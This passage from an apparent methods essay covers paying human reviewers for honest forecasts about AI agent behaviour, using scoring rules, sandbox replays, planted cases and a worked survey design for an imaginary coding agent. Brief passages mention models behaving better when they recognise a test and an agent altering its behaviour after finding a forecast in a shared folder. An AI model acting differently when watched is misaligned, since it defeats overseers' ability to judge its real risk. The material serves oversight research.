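Boeken and colleagues describe two alternatives that don't require random choices. The first pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the reviewer earns $10 when the chosen plan works, plan A is worth $5 on average and plan B $2.50, so the reviewer wants the company to choose A. But the reviewer would earn the same by reporting 99% for A as by reporting 50%. The second alternative elicits the exact number by adding a small quadratic payment for accuracy, provided that this payment can never outweigh the difference between the plans. With a top prize of $2 for accuracy, an honest reviewer earns $6.50 on average, while one who steers the company to B earns at most $4.13 on average.

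To set that limit, the company must know roughly how much better the best plan is than the next one. The method is also hard to apply to disasters. No reviewer would accept a contract that charged them a meaningful share of a million-dollar loss, and a smaller charge would leave them caring too little about the loss.

The other alternative is to score forecasts against the success rate over several runs and remove the part of the error that comes from luck. If a reviewer forecasts f for an option, and the observed rate over n runs is r, the penalty is

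(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

If a reviewer knows the true rate, an honest forecast has an average penalty of zero however predictable the option is, so the reviewer gains nothing by steering the company towards plan B. This requires at least two independent runs of the chosen option. A reviewer who doesn't know the rate still has a reason to steer. Ana, who sees a separate 20% risk of a breach in each run, expects a penalty of zero. Ben, who thinks either all the runs will be clean or none will, expects a penalty of 0.16 even if he is honest. He would do better if the company chose any agent he understood well, including a bad one.

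### Replays, expert verdicts and planted cases

The company could instead try to find out what a stopped action would have done by replaying it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems, and then pay for the forecast as usual. Since a replay harms nobody, the company can use the method from decision markets. For example, it might replay a random tenth of the stopped actions and pay ten times as much for those forecasts.

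A replay works best for a fixed command, such as one that deletes certain files. An agent asked to repeat a whole task may do something different the second time, and a sandbox has no real customers to mislead. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If payment depends only on the sandbox result, a reviewer who thinks a breach is 30% likely in real use but 10% likely in the sandbox should report 10%. The company would then underestimate the danger even though the reviewer answered the paid question honestly.

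In expert adjudication, specialists study the record later and decide whether the stopped action would have caused harm, so the reviewer is forecasting their verdict. If the specialists recognise 70% of harmful actions and wrongly condemn 10% of safe ones, a reviewer who believes harm is 80% likely should report 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%, and one who believes it is 20% likely should report 22%. The company could work out the reviewer's beliefs from these reports if it knew the specialists' error rates and the reviewer had used the same rates, but it would need cases with known answers to estimate them. The specialists should not see the reviewer's forecast, because they may simply agree with it. If they rely on the agent's explanation of what it was trying to do, they are in the same position as the judges who heard a single consultant.

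The company makes the planted cases, so it knows their answers. It mixes them with real cases and pays reviewers only for their forecasts about the planted ones. Reviewers who can't tell which cases are planted have a reason to take care over all of them. If one case in twenty is planted, a top prize of $10 per planted case provides the same average incentive as a top prize of 50 cents for every case.

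The report that maximizes a reviewer's expected pay depends on the share of planted cases that contain a breach. Companies will want many planted breaches, because otherwise they learn little about whether reviewers can spot them. Suppose half the planted cases contain a breach, compared with 1% of real ones. Reviewers are paid only for planted cases, so a reviewer who knows these rates and finds no evidence either way should report 50%, even though the chance for a real case would be 1%. Planting breaches at the real rate would avoid this, but a batch of 50 planted cases would then have only about a 40% chance of containing a breach.

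The company can correct for the difference in two ways. It can give clean planted cases 99 times the weight of those with a breach, so that the paid cases have the same balance as the real ones. Or it can ask for the chance of a breach assuming that the case is planted, and then convert the answer. The odds of a breach are 1 to 1 among planted cases and 1 to 99 among real ones, so the company divides the reported odds by 99. A report of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes about 8% for a real case. Both corrections assume planted breaches look like real ones. Reviewers who learn to recognise the planted cases can concentrate on them and neglect the rest, and a company can't plant a type of misbehaviour it hasn't thought of.

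### Forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

Sometimes a warning leads the company to make the agent safer instead of stopping it. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of breaking a rule when it works freely and a 5% chance when a person must approve every deletion. The company adds this approval step if the reviewer's forecast of a breach is 50% or higher. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast of 50% or higher lowers the chance to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%.

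Boeken and colleagues call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome, and show that conditional forecasts can solve this problem. The reviewer gives two probabilities, 60% without the approval step and 5% with it. Both are correct whatever the company decides, provided the forecast affects the agent's behaviour only through the approval step.

That condition can fail, for example if the agent's developers read the forecast and tighten its instructions, or if the agent finds the forecast in a shared folder and acts differently. The reviewer would then have to make a separate forecast for each possibility, or the company would have to keep the forecast from the developers and the agent. The choice of safeguard must also be unrelated to other causes of breaches. If the company adds the approval step mainly to tasks that look dangerous, a simple comparison of breach rates will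 make the step look less useful than it is.

Asking for conditional forecasts makes a correct answer possible, but reviewers can still earn more by exaggerating a risk to trigger extra safeguards. Suppose a reviewer believes a breach is 40% likely without an approval step and 5% likely with it. If the reviewer reports these numbers honestly, the agent works without the approval step, and the reviewer expects to earn $7.60 under the quadratic rule. Raising the first number to 50% triggers the approval step, and the reviewer then expects to earn $9.53 for the accurate forecast of 5%.

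Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the forecast may influence the decision in any way at all, essentially no ordinary scoring rule that rewards accuracy always makes a correct forecast the forecaster's best choice, even when the forecaster conditions on the right things. The company must either restrict how it uses forecasts or score them differently, as in the methods that pay for results or compare forecasts with rates over several runs.

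### Reviewers with too much to read

Professional reviewers also need to keep their jobs and get through their queues. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the company can get from its agents.

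A forecasting bonus gives reviewers little incentive to read the logs. Under the quadratic rule, going from a belief of p to complete certainty raises the expected payment by p(1 − p) times the top prize. If a reviewer thinks a run is 80% likely to be clean and the top prize is $10, reading the logs raises the expected payment by at most $1.60. If reading them takes half an hour, and the reviewer values that half hour at $30, the top prize would have to be about $190 to make the work worthwhile. When breaches occur in only 1% of runs, it would have to be about $3,000.

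Blame can also undo the effect of the $9.10 payment for stopped actions. A reviewer who thinks an action is 95% likely to be safe earns about 43 cents more on average by allowing it than by stopping it. But they may face criticism if they allow it and it goes wrong, which they think is 5% likely, while nobody will find out if they stop an action that would have been safe. Criticism as bad as losing $8.50 is enough to cancel the gain, and anything worse makes it better for the reviewer to stop the action.

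Pressure to clear the queue has the opposite effect. If colleagues complain whenever the reviewer stops an action, and each complaint is as unpleasant as losing $1, the reviewer does best to report 90% whenever they believe the action is more than 77.5% safe. A company that sees only the reports can't tell whether a reviewer is avoiding blame, avoiding complaints or being honest, but planted cases can reveal a reviewer who stops or approves nearly everything. Paying a reviewer $30 for half an hour of reading is far cheaper than offering a $3,000 prize and hoping they find the time.

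## A procedure for collecting truthful and comparable forecasts

Suppose a research group wants to know what software developers expect from Marlow 2.1, an imaginary coding agent. It asks 200 developers to forecast 20 behaviours, such as finishing a task, asking before installing software, or deleting files the agent should leave alone. The group will compare the forecasts with what the agent does and with forecasts other groups have collected about other agents.

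### Defining the event

Nobody can score a forecast for "Will Marlow delete files?", because the answer depends on the task, the number of attempts and what counts as deleting. Before anyone makes a forecast, the group writes down these details for each behaviour:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Marlow 2.1, build of 11 January 2027, default settings |
| Prompt | The full text of the task, which forecasters also see |
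| Tools | A command line and a copy of the project; no internet access |
| Runs | 100 fresh runs of up to an hour each; the group repeats any run that its own servers interrupt |
| Event | The agent deletes at least one file outside the "build" folder, even if it later restores the file |
| Grader | A script that reads the log of file operations; two engineers check a random tenth of the runs |
| Date | All runs between 1 and 5 February 2027 |

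The build matters because a company can change a hosted model without changing the model's name. The number of runs determines how precisely the group can estimate the true rate. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for a measured rate of 50% and about six for a measured rate of 10%. If none of the 100 runs contains a deletion, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so measuring rarer behaviours takes more runs.

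The engineers check the grader because its mistakes change the measured rate against which forecasts are scored. If an AI grader caught 95% of deletions but also flagged 2% of clean runs, it would measure a true deletion rate of 5% as almost 7%, and a developer who had correctly forecast 5% would seem too optimistic.

The group draws the 20 behaviours at random from a list of 60 that it wrote before running the agent, so it can't pick the ones with surprising results. It finishes the runs before the survey opens so it can pay people the same day, but hides the results from everyone who deals with participants.

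### The question

Each behaviour has its own screen, and the order is random. The question about deletions reads:

> Marlow 2.1 made 100 attempts at the task above. We will pick one at random. What is the chance that Marlow deleted at least one file outside the "build" folder during that attempt? A file counts even if Marlow restored it later. Type a number from 0 to 100. You may use one decimal place.

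The group asks about one random run because a developer's belief about it is a single probability. Developers type their answers so that they can enter exact numbers, and the decimal place lets them distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk.

A company that plans thousands of runs may need the whole distribution. Healy suggests dividing the possible results into ranges, asking for the probability of each, and paying for one range drawn at random. With 100 runs, the ranges could be 0, 1 to 50, 51 to 99, and 100 clean runs. Ana, who sees an independent 20% risk in each run, would put nearly all her probability on 51 to 99. Ben, who expects all the runs to turn out the same way, would put 80% on 100 and 20% on 0. Such answers are comparable across studies only if the studies use the same ranges, because people tend to spread their probability over whatever ranges they see. Eyting and Schmidt (2021)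 avoid ranges by asking for several point predictions of the same number. Participants in their laboratory experiment were faster with this method and found it easier.

### Choosing the payment

Flat pay suits short surveys of the general public about familiar things, when respondents have no reason to misreport. Burdea and Woon think complex payments may not be worth the trouble if the quantities are easy to work out, time is short, or the platform can't vary what it pays.

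The case for the binarized rule is strongest when the questions are hard and the main worry is that people will answer 50% without thinking. Burdea and Woon's workers gave the fewest such answers under this rule, and when they moved away from 50%, they were more likely to move in the right direction than workers under the other rules. The rule also gives a stronger incentive than a price list with the same prize. Its drawbacks are the misreports linked to its payment display and the larger errors that Banko-Ferran and colleagues found online.

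A price list requires fewer assumptions about people's preferences, but it takes longer to explain. It suits people who have time for the instructions and might otherwise distort their answers, such as specialists whose forecasts will inform a decision. None of the three payments can offset the incentive to misreport created by a large bonus or a threat to someone's job.

For Marlow, the group chooses a price list with a $10 prize because developers can follow the method, the questions take thought, and many developers have favourite tools they might want to defend. The choice rests more on theory than on experiments, because nobody has compared the three payment schemes on forecasts about AI. The group excludes anyone who works for Marlow's maker or owns its shares, and pays for one answer drawn at random so that forecasters can't use one forecast to hedge another.

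The instructions explain the list in words:

> We will pick one of your answers at random, and then a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is no higher than your answer, you win $10 if the event happened in the run we picked. If the number is higher, you have that percentage chance of winning $10. An honest answer always gives you the bet you think you are more likely to win. For example, suppose you believe an event is 80% likely but answer 60%, and the number is 70. You then have a 70% chance of winning $10, when an honest answer would have given you a bet you thought had an 80% chance.

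Developers then take a short test on this rule and on the meaning of the scale. The payment details stay in the instructions and an optional pop-up window, because a running display of the payment seems to distract people. In the Ohio experiment, Healy found that students who saw no payment details did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones, so explaining the payment may help people focus.

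### Search engines and chatbots

Paying for accuracy can make people look up the answer. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, asked 3,696 German internet users to estimate public spending per school pupil. They offered a random half about 35 cents extra for a roughly correct answer. The reward raised the share of answers that exactly matched a top Google result from 2% to about 14%. In another survey, telling people they could search the internet, without offering a reward, raised that share by nine percentage points.

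The reward also raised the share of roughly correct answers from 37% to 50%. If the people who searched would otherwise have answered like everyone else, searching explains a little over half of this gain. Some of the rest may come from real effort, because the reward also reduced the number of absurdly low answers, while the invitation to search did not. When Grewenig and colleagues asked about average earnings by level of education, which were hard to find online, the reward made people spend more time but did not improve their answers.

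A developer can also ask a chatbot. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort. The models solved every addition problem and over 90% of the letter-decoding problems. At 25 cents per correct answer, a participant using any of the models would have made a profit. The models did badly at Sudoku and at counting zeros in a grid, but newer versions nearly always did better than older ones. All of these models date from before May 2026, so a group that wants to use such tasks to detect AI should first try them on current models.

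Belotti and colleagues suggest two other signs of automation, which are performance that doesn't change with financial incentives and performance that shows neither learning nor fatigue. Neither would work well here, because Burdea and Woon's human workers were also about equally accurate with and without incentives, and 20 forecasts without feedback give people little chance to learn.

The group therefore writes new tasks and publishes no results until the survey closes, so participants have nothing to look up. It also puts the 20 questions to the most popular chatbots and looks for participants whose forecasts match a chatbot's on question after question, much as Grewenig and colleagues looked for answers that matched the numbers found through Google. It asks participants for a written reason for one forecast so that it can check for AI use. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a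 tool, introduced in May 2025, that does this for open-ended answers. At the end, when the answer can't affect their pay, the group asks participants whether they had help. It publishes the results with and without the suspected cases.

Whether to forbid searching and chatbots depends on the purpose. This group wants to know what developers expect, so it forbids both. A company that wants the best possible forecast should allow both and record their use. But if 200 people consult the same chatbot, the average of their forecasts may contain little more information than a single forecast.

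### Finding 200 people

Estimates of how many online participants are AI agents differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as AI agents, but 1% or fewer on every other platform. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific, which recruits survey participants, paid for the study and made the detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and cleared all 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents can pass as survey respondents, objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

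*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms, and 6% to 41% of participants failed them, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies' estimates of the size of the problem differ, but both found large gaps between platforms. The first study also found that the quality of human answers varied by platform, and that this did several times more damage than AI agents. Its best answers came from companies that recruit their own panels.

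Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting in two stages, with a short first study to find careful participants for the main one. The researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, according to the Association for Psychological Science article *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. About a tenth of the people who started Burdea and Woon's study dropped out. If each stage loses a tenth of its participants, screening 250 people will leave about 200.

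The group screens participants for attention and signs of automation, but not for skill with probabilities. Removing people who are bad with probabilities would make the forecasts look better and the sample less like the developers it is meant to represent. The group measures this skill separately and accounts for it in the analysis, as Burdea and Woon recommend.

### The budget

Each developer answers 30 questions: the 20 about Marlow, five about an older agent and five with known answers. The session takes about 45 minutes. The agent and labour costs are assumptions, and the recruitment platform's fee is extra.

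| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Screening: 250 people at $1.50 | $375 |
| Main survey: 200 people at $30 | $6,000 |
| Prizes: 200 draws for $10, with an average chance of two-thirds | $1,333 |
| Agent: 2,000 runs at $1 | $2,000 |
| Checking 200 runs by hand: 20 hours at $50 | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,708 |

The prizes cost about $1,333 if honest beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and at most $2,000. They encourage developers to answer honestly but give them little reason to put effort into their forecasts. With beliefs spread this way, someone who answers 50% to every question loses only 42 cents on average. Raising that loss to $10 would require a prize of $240 and bring the total cost to about $32,000, so the group pays people properly for their time instead of raising the prize.

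### Measuring and correcting reporting bias

The group uses the five questions with known answers to see how people report a probability when it knows what they believe. Such questions can look like a trick, so the group puts them in the same format as the questions about Marlow and explains that some questions contain their own answer. In one, people read that an older agent deleted a file in 15 of 100 finished runs, then give the chance that a randomly picked run is one of them. The other four have answers of 5%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The group avoids 50% because it couldn't detect a pull towards the centre there.

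A simple way to summarise the bias is a slope s, fitted so that

report = 50 + s × (true chance − 50).

A slope of 1 means no bias. With a slope of 0.8, someone who believes 80% reports 74%. The group can recover the belief by dividing the report's 24-point distance from 50 by 0.8, which gives 30, and adding that to 50.

Five answers are too few to correct one person's forecasts. If a typical error is ten points, one person's estimated slope of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.27, so a report of 74% could reflect a belief between 72% and 95%. The average slope of 200 people is accurate to within a few hundredths.

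Correction is therefore most useful for comparing groups. Suppose developers report an average of 80% with a slope of 0.95, while members of the public report 73% with a slope of 0.75. The corrected averages are 82% and 81%, so nearly all of the apparent difference in belief comes from how the two groups report.

Like any such correction, this one assumes that people distort forecasts about Marlow in the same way as stated chances. The assumption is more plausible when the payment, screen and answer format are the same for both. It is less plausible if the errors come from a few people who misread the known-answer questions, because the group would be stretching everyone's forecasts to correct those few. The formula can also give impossible values near the ends of the scale. With a slope of 0.8, it turns a report of 3% into a belief of −9%. The group should leave forecasts of rare behaviour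 uncorrected, and publish raw averages next to any corrected ones. If a conclusion appears only after correction, readers need to know that it depends on the assumption that people distort both kinds of answer in the same way.

### Scores that allow for difficulty

Some agents are easier to forecast than others, so comparing Brier scores across studies can be misleading. These scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Suppose one team scores 0.16 on an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and another scores 0.20 on an agent that succeeds half the time. The first team has the better score, but only the second did better than a base-rate forecast. Always forecasting 90% for the first agent would have scored 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and always forecasting 50% for the second would have scored 0.25.

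A skill score puts the comparison in one number:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ benchmark's Brier score).

The first team's skill is 1 − 0.16/0.09 = −0.78, and the second's is 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who matches the benchmark has a skill of 0.

The base rate is a demanding benchmark because nobody knew it in advance. If the first agent's previous version succeeded 70% of the time, someone who repeated that figure would have scored 0.13, and the team's skill against this benchmark is −0.23. A group should choose its benchmark before seeing any results, and it should not pay people by their skill scores. The base rate in the formula depends on the same outcomes as the forecaster's score, so an honest report does not always give the best expected skill score, even though the Brier score itself is proper.

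The Brier score also has three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, the group sorts the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency of the event, so zero is perfect. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate, and it is large when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which no forecaster can change.

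The table shows three people's forecasts for the agent that succeeds half the time. Each person gives a high forecast for half the runs and a low one for the rest.

| Forecasts | How often the agent succeeded | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 80% or 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 60% or 40% | 80% or 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 72% or 28% | 72% or 28% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

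All three forecasters have the same score, but the first two know more than the third about which runs will succeed. The first is overconfident and the second is too cautious. The calibration term doesn't distinguish these errors because it squares the difference between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, so the group should also publish those frequencies. Because each developer makes only 20 forecasts, the group splits the score into its components for the whole sample rather than for each person.

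For the analysis, the group scores each forecast against all 100 runs, not just the one drawn for payment, which removes most of the luck from the scores. The number of behaviours limits the group's conclusions more than the number of people does. If developers' average error varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 20 behaviours has a standard error of at least 3.4 points, however many developers take part. If the group used 40 behaviours and showed each developer half of them, the standard error would be about 2.4 points.

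### Anchor questions

Skill scores adjust for differences between agents. To adjust for differences between samples of people as well, studies need some questions in common, which is why they include the five questions about an older agent. That agent runs on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, so every group can ask about exactly the same system in the same words.

Suppose the developers forecast an average success rate of 62% for the older agent and 70% for Marlow. Another study's participants forecast 70% for the older agent and 81% for a rival to Marlow. The rival's forecast is 11 points higher than Marlow's, but the second group was also eight points more optimistic about the older agent. If it was eight points more optimistic about new agents too, only three of the 11 points reflect a difference between the agents.

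The known-answer questions help explain the eight-point gap between the samples. If both samples report the stated chances in the same way, the second probably does think more highly of the older agent. If the slope of reported chances against stated chances differs between the samples, the payment or the screen may be responsible for the gap.

Anchor questions can't be reused once their answers are public. Research groups could share a large pool of tasks for the older agent and keep the results private. Each new study would repeat some of the previous study's questions and add a few from the pool.

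### A standing oversight team

A company whose eight reviewers assess agents every week can use the same event definitions, and its software can fill them in automatically. The reviewers should forecast the chance of a clean run, because a price list whose bets pay out on clean runs never rewards a reviewer for sabotaging one. They read the logs during paid working time.

Each month, the company draws one forecast per reviewer and pays up to $100 for it under the price list. This costs at most $9,600 a year. A reviewer who believes the probability is 90% but always reports 50% gives up about $8 a month. That is far too little to outweigh blame for a failed run, so managers should judge reviewers by their average scores. For actions that reviewers stop, the company scores forecasts with sandbox replays or planted cases.

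Reviewers may use AI tools, as long as the company records which ones. They forecast once before reading the agent's own account of its work and once afterwards, and either forecast may count for payment. The company can then see whether reading the account improves reviewers' forecasts or only makes them more confident.

A permanent team also provides enough data to correct each reviewer's forecasts individually. If each reviewer answers five known-answer questions a month, the margin of error on their slope falls to about 0.08 after a year. A report of 74% from a reviewer with a slope of 0.8 then implies a belief between 77% and 83%. But regular reviewers will soon recognise these questions and may copy the stated number without thinking, which would make the slope of little use for correcting their other forecasts.

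### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a set of forecasts or compare it with another:

- the agent's version, settings, prompt and tools, and the dates of the runs
- the exact event, the number of runs, the grader and its measured error rates
- how the researchers chose the behaviours, and whether they had seen any results
- the full wording of the questions, the answer format and the order
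- whether people forecast one run, a share of runs or a distribution
- the payment formula, the prize, the chance that each answer counts, and what people saw of all this on screen
- who took part, how the researchers found and screened them, and how many dropped out
- participants' stakes in the outcome, and any power to affect it
- the rules on outside help, and how many people seem to have broken them
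- answers to the comprehension, known-answer and anchor questions
- the average forecast and the observed rate for each behaviour
- Brier scores with their three parts, and skill scores with their benchmark
- raw results next to any corrected ones, and the individual forecasts as a data file.

### When unpaid forecasts are good enough

Researchers can pay participants only for their time, not for accuracy, if participants have no stake in the agent and can answer from what they already know. Paying only for time is better when the answer is easy to find online and the researcher wants to know what people believed before they looked. If nobody will be able to check whether an event happened, researchers can't base payment on the outcome, but they can still use known-answer and anchor questions.

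Experiments can also tolerate more noise than surveys. If a researcher randomly shows half the participants an example of the agent failing and asks everyone the same unpaid question, careless answers will usually shrink the difference between the halves but won't create one. In a survey that reports an average of 62%, however, careless answers could move the average in either direction.

A group that is unsure whether to pay for accuracy can run a pilot with 100 people and offer accuracy payments to a random half. If participants' average forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the pilot could easily miss a difference of less than six points between the halves. A null result would therefore justify leaving out the payments only if an error of that size wouldn't matter.
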